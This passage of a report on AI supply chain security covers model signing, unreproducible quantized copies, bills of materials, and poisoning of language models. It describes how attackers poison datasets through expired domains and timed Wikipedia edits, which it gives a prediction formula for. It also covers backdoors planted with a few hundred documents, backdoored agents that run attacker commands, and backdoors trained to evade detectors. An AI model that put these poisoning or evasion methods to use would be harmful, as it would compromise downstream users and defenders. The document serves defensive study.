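In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that maintains shared security tools, published a standard format for signing models. A model is usually a folder of several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that signing each file separately could let the files get out of sync and would give users many more checks to run. The format instead puts the hash of every file into one list, called a manifest, which the publisher signs (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A made-up manifest for the complaint sorter's model might look like this.

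| File | Hash (shortened) |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 9f2c71… |
| tokenizer.json | 41ab08… |
| config.json | c07e5d… |

A model's signature goes into a separate file, so signing works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. The publisher can sign with Sigstore's keyless method, a company certificate or an ordinary key. The signing tool can hash very large weight files in portions.

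To check a model, a user gives the tool the model's folder, the signature file and the identity she expects, such as an email address and the service that vouches for it. The tool confirms that the signature came from that identity, then hashes the model's files and compares the results with the manifest. If someone has changed only the tokenizer, its hash won't match and the check fails. The check also catches changes to scripts and settings files, like those Arif and colleagues made while leaving the weights alone, as long as the publisher included those files in the manifest.

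A signature check is only as secure as the way the user learned the signer's expected identity. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running models locally, makes the same point about hash comparisons and the expected hash. The account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed its files as Open-OSS, and the check would have succeeded for a user who copied that identity from the fake page. The checking tool could also be fake. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to install it from PyPI and recommends checking the package's hash first.

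CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. The second claim holds only for users who check the signature themselves, against a signer's identity they didn't get from the hub.

### Who signs models and who checks them

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalog. It says NGC was the first major model hub to offer model signing. Signed models carry a badge, and customers can download the signature and check it against NVIDIA's public certificate.

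OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle in which authors upload their models as usual. Kaggle then automatically signs the files in the author's name using Sigstore and stores the signature beside them. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but the Kaggle integration it describes is a prototype.

Automatic signing requires no work from authors, so it probably has the best chance of getting most models signed. But an attacker who uploaded malicious files with a stolen token could receive a valid signature for them. The signature would still expose changes made after the upload, for example on a mirror.

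Few publishers on Hugging Face signed anything in 2023, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Developers don't seem to verify models much either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* analyzed how 1,156 Python files in 817 GitHub repositories loaded models that a scanner had flagged. None of the recurring patterns it found in the code included a signature or hash check. When the code did check something before loading a model, it was usually a practical matter, such as whether a saved copy already existed. More careful developers may avoid flagged models, so developers in general are probably somewhat more careful than this sample suggests.

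### Signed weights are often not what people run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy of the developer's release, with the weights rounded to less precise numbers, often about 4 bits each, to save memory. Usually a third party makes this copy and publishes it as a GGUF file. The third party can sign the copy, but the signature only shows who made it, not whether it was made faithfully from the original weights.

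A user could check a converted model file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, as with a reproducible build. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, are reproducible in Debian's own tests. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether the same is possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 they could assess recorded the environment used to make the file, such as the compiler and its settings, so none met their standard.

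A score of zero was partly inevitable, because the GGUF format has no field for this information. But the researchers also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models, and only 19 included the version of the conversion program used. In a trial with four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the missing precision of each stored part, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight did on ARM processors. A file from an older release of the program still didn't match.

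Better records would solve much of the problem for new releases. One compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text, but it isn't the default. Publishers would also have to share the calibration file, a set of measurements that guides the rounding, because the researchers could not recreate it exactly. An exact match would still not reveal whether someone had designed the original weights to misbehave after rounding.

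### A list of web addresses is an unpinned dependency

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses instead of image files. LAION-5B, for example, contains five billion addresses with captions. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and copyright or privacy rules can prevent a publisher from copying them, so each user downloads them from the original websites. The list can have a fixed version, but every address in it is a mutable reference, because whoever controls the website can change what the address returns.

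If the website's domain expires, anyone can buy it, as an attacker did with the ctx maintainer's email domain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found expired domains in all ten datasets they first examined. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
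|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The cheapest domains host many images each, so for $60 a year an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had expired by the day it was released.

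The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether people still downloaded them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning only an error message. They counted a computer as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled and at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. By this strict test, people downloaded LAION-400M at least 10 times a month and Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29 times.

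The researchers also tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model mislabeled a picture they had chosen. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. These attacks need fewer images than $60 buys, but the images must already have suitable captions because the attacker can't change them. The researchers therefore looked for domains hosting such images, on a budget of $1,000.

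Fast Company quotes Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, as doubting that attackers would go to the trouble of choosing domains and preparing images. The evidence so far supports his view. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks on Conceptual Captions 3M and found one domain with a new owner and changed images. It belonged to a reseller showing an advertisement. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M. Still, the cost is low enough that a determined attacker with a particular target might try.

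### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Some datasets store the text itself but copy it from pages that anyone can edit. Developers who train models on Wikipedia normally use its official twice-monthly snapshots. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot copies a page before they fix it, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently.

An attacker can predict when this will happen. Several programs copy the English articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same speed each time, and the whole job takes about a day. Wikipedia publishes the starting time, so the attacker can estimate when the snapshot will reach a given article:

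predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after starting, and the new one starts at midnight, the attacker would make the edit shortly before 5 a.m. Carlini and colleagues found such predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for other uncertainty, they assumed an attacker could make the edit within an hour before the snapshot reached the article. About 32% of the removals in their data took longer than an hour.

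"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. For the other languages studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves. Their estimate leaves out the limits and bans that would stop anyone from vandalizing hundreds of thousands of articles, but an attacker might need to change only a few.

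### How well hashes protect datasets

The remedy for expired domains is the same as for packages. The publisher records a hash of each image when collecting it, and the download tool discards any image that no longer matches. This stops the attack completely, but it discards many harmless images too, because websites often resize or recompress them.

Carlini and colleagues checked the online images in Conceptual Captions 3M against an original copy of the dataset from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would therefore have rejected 62% of the images still available, and nearly all of the rejected images were presumably harmless. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

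Wikipedia's snapshots need a different remedy, because the text is already malicious when Wikipedia copies it. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections before releasing it. In a day, editors would catch about 90% of the bad edits they eventually remove, compared with 50% in five minutes. The delay resembles the waiting period some developers use for new packages.

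The publishers of six datasets, four of them from LAION, released hashes of their images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the downloads they saw, but users have to turn it on. Three datasets that appeared after the paper first came out (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

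Datasets stored on a hub are easier to protect. The developer of the complaint sorter can pin hers to a commit hash, which protects the data unless the files are another list of links. But according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Hugging Face's Datasets library skips checksums by default to save time, so she would have to turn on the full check.

### What a bill of materials for AI records

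CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main standard formats for software bills of materials. Both now have AI extensions covering models, datasets, frameworks and settings, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a model card attached. SPDX describes the model and the dataset as separate items and records how they are related, for example that the model was trained on the dataset.

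One tool the paper describes also labels each entry as declared (someone stated it), inferred (a program worked it out) or unresolved. Here is a short, made-up bill for the complaint sorter's model:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | complaint-sorter 1.2, weights hash 9f2c71… | Inferred |
| Base model | examplelab/textbase, commit 12d9e4… | Declared |
| Method | Fine-tuning | Declared |
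| Training data | complaints-en, commit 77b0c3…, 8,000 examples | Declared |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | Unresolved |
| Framework | PyTorch 2.13.0 | Inferred |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Declared |
| Known limits | English only; not tested on legal complaints | Declared |

If someone discovers that the dataset `complaints-en` contains poisoned text, a company can search its bills of materials for that name to find the models trained on it. The search will miss any model whose developer left the training data entry blank, and a developer can't list a base model's training data unless its publisher disclosed it.

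Many publishers don't disclose a model's license, its training data or how they made it from an earlier model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. The license entry was empty for more than half of them, and the entry for how the publisher had made the model from an earlier one was also empty for more than half. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an older study of 159,000 models, which found that publishers disclosed the training datasets for 14% and specified a license for 32%.

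In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, all with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had all the fields that CycloneDX requires, but those fields cover only the basic structure and identify the model, and a program can probably fill them in for almost anything. Information on limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was often missing. The roughly 2.8 million other models on the hub are probably documented less well, since *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded.

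A generator that reads model cards can't recover details that nobody recorded. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that instead runs during training. It records the datasets, their hashes and the computing environment, then signs the result. This should be more reliable than asking a publisher to remember the details months later, but it can't help with the millions of models that already exist.

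### Why a model can have several parents

A fine-tuned model can inherit problems from its base model or from the dataset used to adjust it, and its tokenizer may come from somewhere else. Merging adds more parent models. In the simplest kind of merge, someone averages the weights of two models that have the same structure. A weight of 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. But 0.1 and 0.7 also average to 0.4, so nobody can work out the parents from the merged model alone. If the publisher doesn't name them, a later user has little chance of discovering that one of them was bad.

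A model may also be modified several times, as when one person merges two fine-tuned models and another quantizes the result. CoSAI proposes chained signatures, in which the publisher of each new model signs a statement identifying the models it was made from. This would require every publisher in the chain to take part.

Software can predict some of the missing history. Most language models come with a settings file whose settings change in predictable ways when someone fine-tunes or quantizes the model. Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to fill in missing entries using these changes and the model's tags. The number of family histories they could trace more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. (Their paper calls this an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the increase as a share of the final total.) These histories are partly predictions, and the program predicted a model's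 task correctly about 91.3% of the time. That is good enough to suggest which models a company should investigate, but not to prove where a model came from.

### How far flagged models spread

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names, then looked for fine-tuned descendants and for apps on Hugging Face that used them.

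| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The language model `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, which classifies the tone of a text, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned descendants had moved to safetensors.

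Many of these flags may be false alarms, as with other scans of pickle files. The model that appeared most often on GitHub was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for its own tests. But the search would have missed private code and any program that builds the model's name from separate pieces.

The researchers also examined how some of the projects loaded these models and found 554 potentially unsafe places in the code, 553 of which matched the problem the database had reported. This count is probably too high for up-to-date systems because it includes calls to `torch.load` that don't specify the weights-only mode, which is now PyTorch's default. But 48 places explicitly allowed custom code from the model's repository to run.

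### Missing notices and recalls

Scanners and update bots can respond to a flaw in a Python package because a public, machine-readable database lists the affected versions. For models, parts of this process exist at best.

| Step | Package | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the flaw | A database entry that names the affected versions | A scanner's warning on the model's page |
| Find affected projects | Tools compare the entry with dependency lists | Someone searches the code for the model's name |
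| Warn those who built on it | The same tools follow transitive dependencies | No automatic warning for owners of fine-tuned or merged models |
| Deliver a fix | A new version, which update bots can propose | New files from the owner; each descendant may need its own fix |

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* recommends machine-readable vulnerability records that cover both a model and the models derived from it. Each record would need to identify the exact commit and the affected files, since a repository may hold both a dangerous pickle file and a harmless safetensors copy. It would also need to state whether derived models inherit the flaw. Converting the weights to another format removes a malicious instruction in a pickle file, but poisoned training data may affect every model made from those weights.

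Recalling a bad model is harder still. A hub can delete it or block downloads to keep new users from getting it, but copies remain on people's machines and inside container images, and the hub has no list of everyone to contact. Deleting the repository could also hinder an investigation, because its page may hold the only record of what the model was and which models were derived from it.

A notice also has to reach the place where people get the model. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face, and no standard tool synchronizes the two. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sites for 904 models from 325 projects. On average, activity on GitHub took 15.82 days to show up on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of the projects, activity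 on the two sites hardly overlapped, and often one site was inactive while work continued on the other.

The developer of one Indonesian language model kept changing its GitHub repository during July and August 2020, including which base model the code used. Nothing changed on Hugging Face until September 22, and then only a few of the updates appeared there. The study mainly compared the timing of changes, not their content, and many edits to training code don't require new weights. But a developer who reads on GitHub that someone has fixed a problem can't assume that the model she downloads from Hugging Face includes the fix. She couldn't find out by checking the signature either, because the old files would still match their manifest.

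## Where does the comparison with ordinary software break down?

A signature can show that a model file is the one its publisher released, but the developer of the complaint sorter also needs to know how the model will behave. In principle, someone can learn how ordinary code will behave by reading it, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. People disagree about how much this matters for security.

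One view is that AI supply chain security is mostly ordinary software security applied late. The malicious releases of LiteLLM and Ultralytics, the fake torchtriton package and the open Ray clusters all involved ordinary code, accounts and servers, and well-known precautions would have stopped most of the damage. On this view, opaque weights are a new form of a familiar problem, because programmers have always run files they couldn't read.

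The other view is that trained models need new methods. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that people can inspect a script or settings file to see what it does, or regenerate it from its source. A model's behavior comes from its training data and a partly random process, and inspecting the model file doesn't reveal that behavior. They conclude that reproducible builds and signed attestations don't carry over to trained models.

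Microsoft takes a position between these. Its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with a model's code as a well-understood risk, for which malware scanners and ordinary security practices are the first line of defense. Microsoft wants new tools for behavior that an attacker has hidden in the weights.

### A backdoor with no trace in the source

A careful reader can miss things in ordinary programs too. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into a file a computer can run.

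Thompson first changed the compiler's source code so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a backdoor that accepted a password he knew as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into any new copy of itself. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but every compiler built with the installed one still added the backdoor to the login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

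In 2005, David A. Wheeler published diverse double-compiling, a way to detect this attack. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independently written compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source describes, though its file will differ from the suspect's. The auditor then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the final file should match it bit for bit. To pass this check, an attacker would also need to have planted a matching backdoor in the second compiler.

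The check works only if a compiler always produces the same file from the same source. It shows only that the file matches the source, so someone still has to read the source.

A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, together with the training program, its settings and the random numbers it used. Training corresponds to compiling, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. To do the equivalent of Wheeler's check, another organization would have to repeat the training with independent hardware and software and compare the weights. This would be very expensive for a large model, and most publishers don't release all the data. Even if the organization had the money and the data, its weights would probably differ from the original ones.

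### Why training rarely repeats exactly

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each addition produces 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

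| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100; 100 + 0.4 is again rounded to 100 | 100 |
| Small numbers first | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8; 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, rounded to 101 | 101 |

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

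A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, which often add their parts to the total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, identifies this varying order as the typical reason training doesn't repeat exactly. A tiny difference in one step slightly changes the weights, and this affects every later step. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs with the same configuration can end with meaningfully different models. Changing the type of GPU can also change the weights, even with the same data order and random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

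Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they call training "inherently non-reproducible". DeepSeek wrote GPU programs that fix the order in which numbers are added, and reports that they give bit-for-bit repeatable results with little loss of speed. *DASH* (2026) describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, although repeatability can reduce hardware throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method makes one of the affected steps up to 1.28 times faster. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repetition is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

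But companies want repeatable training largely to find bugs on their own machines, and an outside auditor may have different hardware. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a way to make training in a compact number format give identical results across platforms. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* has the trainer give the auditor extra information to cancel out rounding differences between types of GPU. Neither approach can verify the many existing models whose makers didn't keep the necessary records.

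### When a valid attestation accompanies a poisoned model

Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a company's training cluster and makes it produce a backdoored model. The company's systems then sign the weights and an attestation of how they were made, and a customer who checks both finds them valid. An outsider could check an ordinary program with a reproducible build by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. But even an honest repeat of the model's training would give a different hash, so a mismatch would not show tampering. SLSA and in-toto, they argue, only move the customer's trust from the file to whoever signs the attestation.

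Tampered releases of ordinary software can also have valid signatures, as the SolarWinds update and LiteLLM's October release did. But Singh found the tampering in LiteLLM by comparing the release with its public source code, and no such check exists for most models.

Exactly repeatable training would expose some attacks but not others.

| What the attacker did | Would an exact repeat of the training reveal it? |
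|---|---|
| Replaced the finished weights | Yes |
| Changed the training program or the weights during the run | Yes, if the auditor uses a clean program and clean machines |
| Rigged the random numbers | No, unless the auditor supplies or checks them |
| Added poisoned documents to the training data | No, because the repeat would learn the same backdoor |

Models differ most from Thompson's compiler when the attack is poisoned data. His backdoor was missing from the source code, so an independent rebuild could expose it. A poisoned document is present in the model's "source", its training data, but that data contains more text than anyone could read.

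Cesarano and Monperrus's most practical suggestion is to reduce how much of the process people must take on trust. Preparing the data, converting file formats and quantizing the weights can all be made repeatable, so outsiders could check those steps with hashes. This would help with quantized copies, whose publishers currently record too little for anyone to reproduce them. The training run, which their hypothetical attacker targeted, would still need an attestation.

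Special hardware could make that attestation harder to fake. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what ran there, using a key that the rest of the computer can't read. Customers would still have to trust the chip's maker. Cesarano and Monperrus say such systems don't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. A run that used poisoned data would also receive a valid attestation.

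Another possibility is to repeat the training several times and check whether the published model falls within the normal range of results. This doesn't require an exact match, but it could miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase, because such a backdoor might change the model's ordinary behavior less than a new random seed would.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

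The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Carlini and colleagues' estimates for Wikipedia suggest that an attacker could get far more than 250 altered pages into a dataset.

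The experiment tested only a simple behavior, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the most capable models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

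A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and made the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the most effective version worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

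That amount of poison was roughly 500,000 documents, so the study does not show that 250 documents are enough for a serious attack on an agent. With 2,500 documents and a different, less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. In a run with 20 times as many documents, it worked on only 0.8%, but each figure comes from a single model, so the difference is probably noise. Without the trigger, the rate on the same tasks was zero.

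Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

### Backdoors that provably resist detection

Even an expert with all of a model's weights may be unable to find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get anyone's application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

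One construction uses a digital signature to add a backdoor to any model. The model behaves unusually only when its input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Someone who can only send inputs and observe the answers therefore has practically no chance of finding the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover an examiner who can also look inside the model.

In their stronger result, the attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data and rigs only the random numbers. An examiner who has the weights and the training data still can't tell the model from a clean one in any practical amount of time. The proof relies on the kind of assumption used in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for computers to solve efficiently. It covers only two types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and both are far simpler than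 a language model.

Newer work covers deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of them, backdoored and honest versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which is a different ability from making an agent obey a secret phrase. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to modern networks, but the original proofs no longer apply directly, and the claim that no practical test would find the backdoor is only a conjecture.

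All these attackers control the training process or the weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only plant documents is in a weaker position. If a model can learn to recognize a secret type of trigger from poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same training and learn to recognize it too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

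Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of numbers. With an easy rule, the poisoned models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, both did no better than guessing. But defenders need examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. A developer who has just downloaded a model has none, and may not know there is a backdoor to look for.

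### How well detectors work

Most backdoors that researchers have tested don't use cryptography, and detectors find many of them. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a program on the problem for several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast, but works much less well on large models. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor was arguably more successful, but takes far more computing. They consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

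Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers more efficiently by using two tendencies of poisoned models. These models tend to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner prompts them to reproduce fragments of those examples and then tests which fragments affect the model as a trigger would. The models also often respond to part of a trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the whole phrase.

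*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. On a hub with millions of models, even a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested.

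Other methods can give investigators a lead without identifying the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method produced a group of prompts about playing an old-fashioned character, which was close to the right theme, but none set off the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model with its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions, and looks for text whose effect on the early layers has changed unusually. In two small models, it correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on new backdoored models that Khilar trained to keep this signal low, even though their backdoors worked as well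 as before.

Attackers can test malware against scanners too, but developers found that switching from pickle files to formats that can't call functions works better than scanning. Weights have no equivalent defense, because a format could prevent a model from learning unwanted behavior only if there were already a way to recognize that behavior.

Older security measures can still limit what a poisoned model does. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, minimal permissions and human approval for risky commands. An agent that can't run downloaded programs without approval can't carry out a hidden instruction to run one, no matter what triggers the instruction. A poisoned complaint sorter with no internet access could mislabel complaints but not send them to a stranger. These limits help less when the harm comes from the model's output itself, as with a loan decision or a subtle flaw in generated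 code.

### Has anyone used poisoned weights in a real attack?

The best-documented thefts from AI projects, such as those through LiteLLM and the fake Privacy Filter model, mostly used ordinary code. Cesarano and Monperrus begin their argument for new methods with several incidents, including malicious models on Hugging Face and the March attack on LiteLLM. The incidents that were attacks ran harmful code, and none relied on behavior a model had learned.

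In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated that altered weights could be put on a public hub. It edited GPT-J, an open model, to give a false answer about who first walked on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling that of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Although the false answer was in the weights, the attack would have relied on an ordinary lookalike name to get people to download the model.

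Criminals have good reasons to prefer ordinary malware to poisoning training data. A stolen key can be useful within hours, as the LiteLLM attacker showed, while someone who poisons web pages may wait months without knowing whether any company will train on them. The incident record gives a small firm with limited time good reason to fix ordinary weaknesses first.

A lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that poisoned models are rare than it would be for conventional malware. Conventional malware leaves files and network traffic that an investigator can find, but a poisoned model might leave only a bad answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. Even an investigator who finds a trigger could have trouble proving that anybody put it there. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop similar weaknesses by accident, when they learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as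 associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these accidental weaknesses as well.

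## Why do known failures return, and what does the record of past remedies predict?

Most of the known thefts from AI projects relied on weaknesses that programmers had already learned to fix. People usually give four explanations for this: research code becomes a product, the safer option is inconvenient or breaks older programs, the harm falls on someone else, and people without security training build the tools. Each is partly true, but they call for different remedies. A warning may help a developer who doesn't know about a danger, but it won't do much for one who knows and has little reason to act. In that case, someone else may have to change the tools or the rules.

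### Why the same weaknesses return

The classic account of research code in products is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, published in 2015 by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google. They estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. Leftovers from old experiments piled up because nobody gained much by removing them. The paper also warned that another team's data could change without notice and suggested keeping a frozen, versioned copy, which is a form of pinning. It dealt with maintenance problems rather than attackers and relied on experience rather than measurements. Still, it shows that Google's engineers understood the problem of unpinned inputs, yet nine years later only 12% of the applications that Yasmin and colleagues studied stated a model version.

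Moving from research to product still seems difficult. Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organizations for a 2022 paper, and many described trouble fitting a data science team's model into a software product. But research origins don't explain every failure. Ray began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, but the company Anyscale was behind it when researchers reported its missing login in 2023, and Anyscale still took two years to add one. The staff of LiteLLM, another open-source project with a company behind it, knew that a key had leaked but never revoked it.

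Compatibility explains more of the delay. PyTorch took 27 months to make its safer loading mode the default, largely because the change would stop some existing models from loading. Java developers have similar problems. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the company that runs Maven Central, lists four libraries with nearly 1.8 billion downloads of vulnerable versions in 2025, although fixes existed. One was commons-lang, where getting the fix meant moving from version 2 to version 3 and rewriting some code. That fix appeared only in July 2025, so it is unfair to count the whole year's downloads as avoidable. But snappy, a compression library, had a fix from May 2024 that required only a small version upgrade, and Sonatype still classed 99.58% of snappy's downloads as avoidable.

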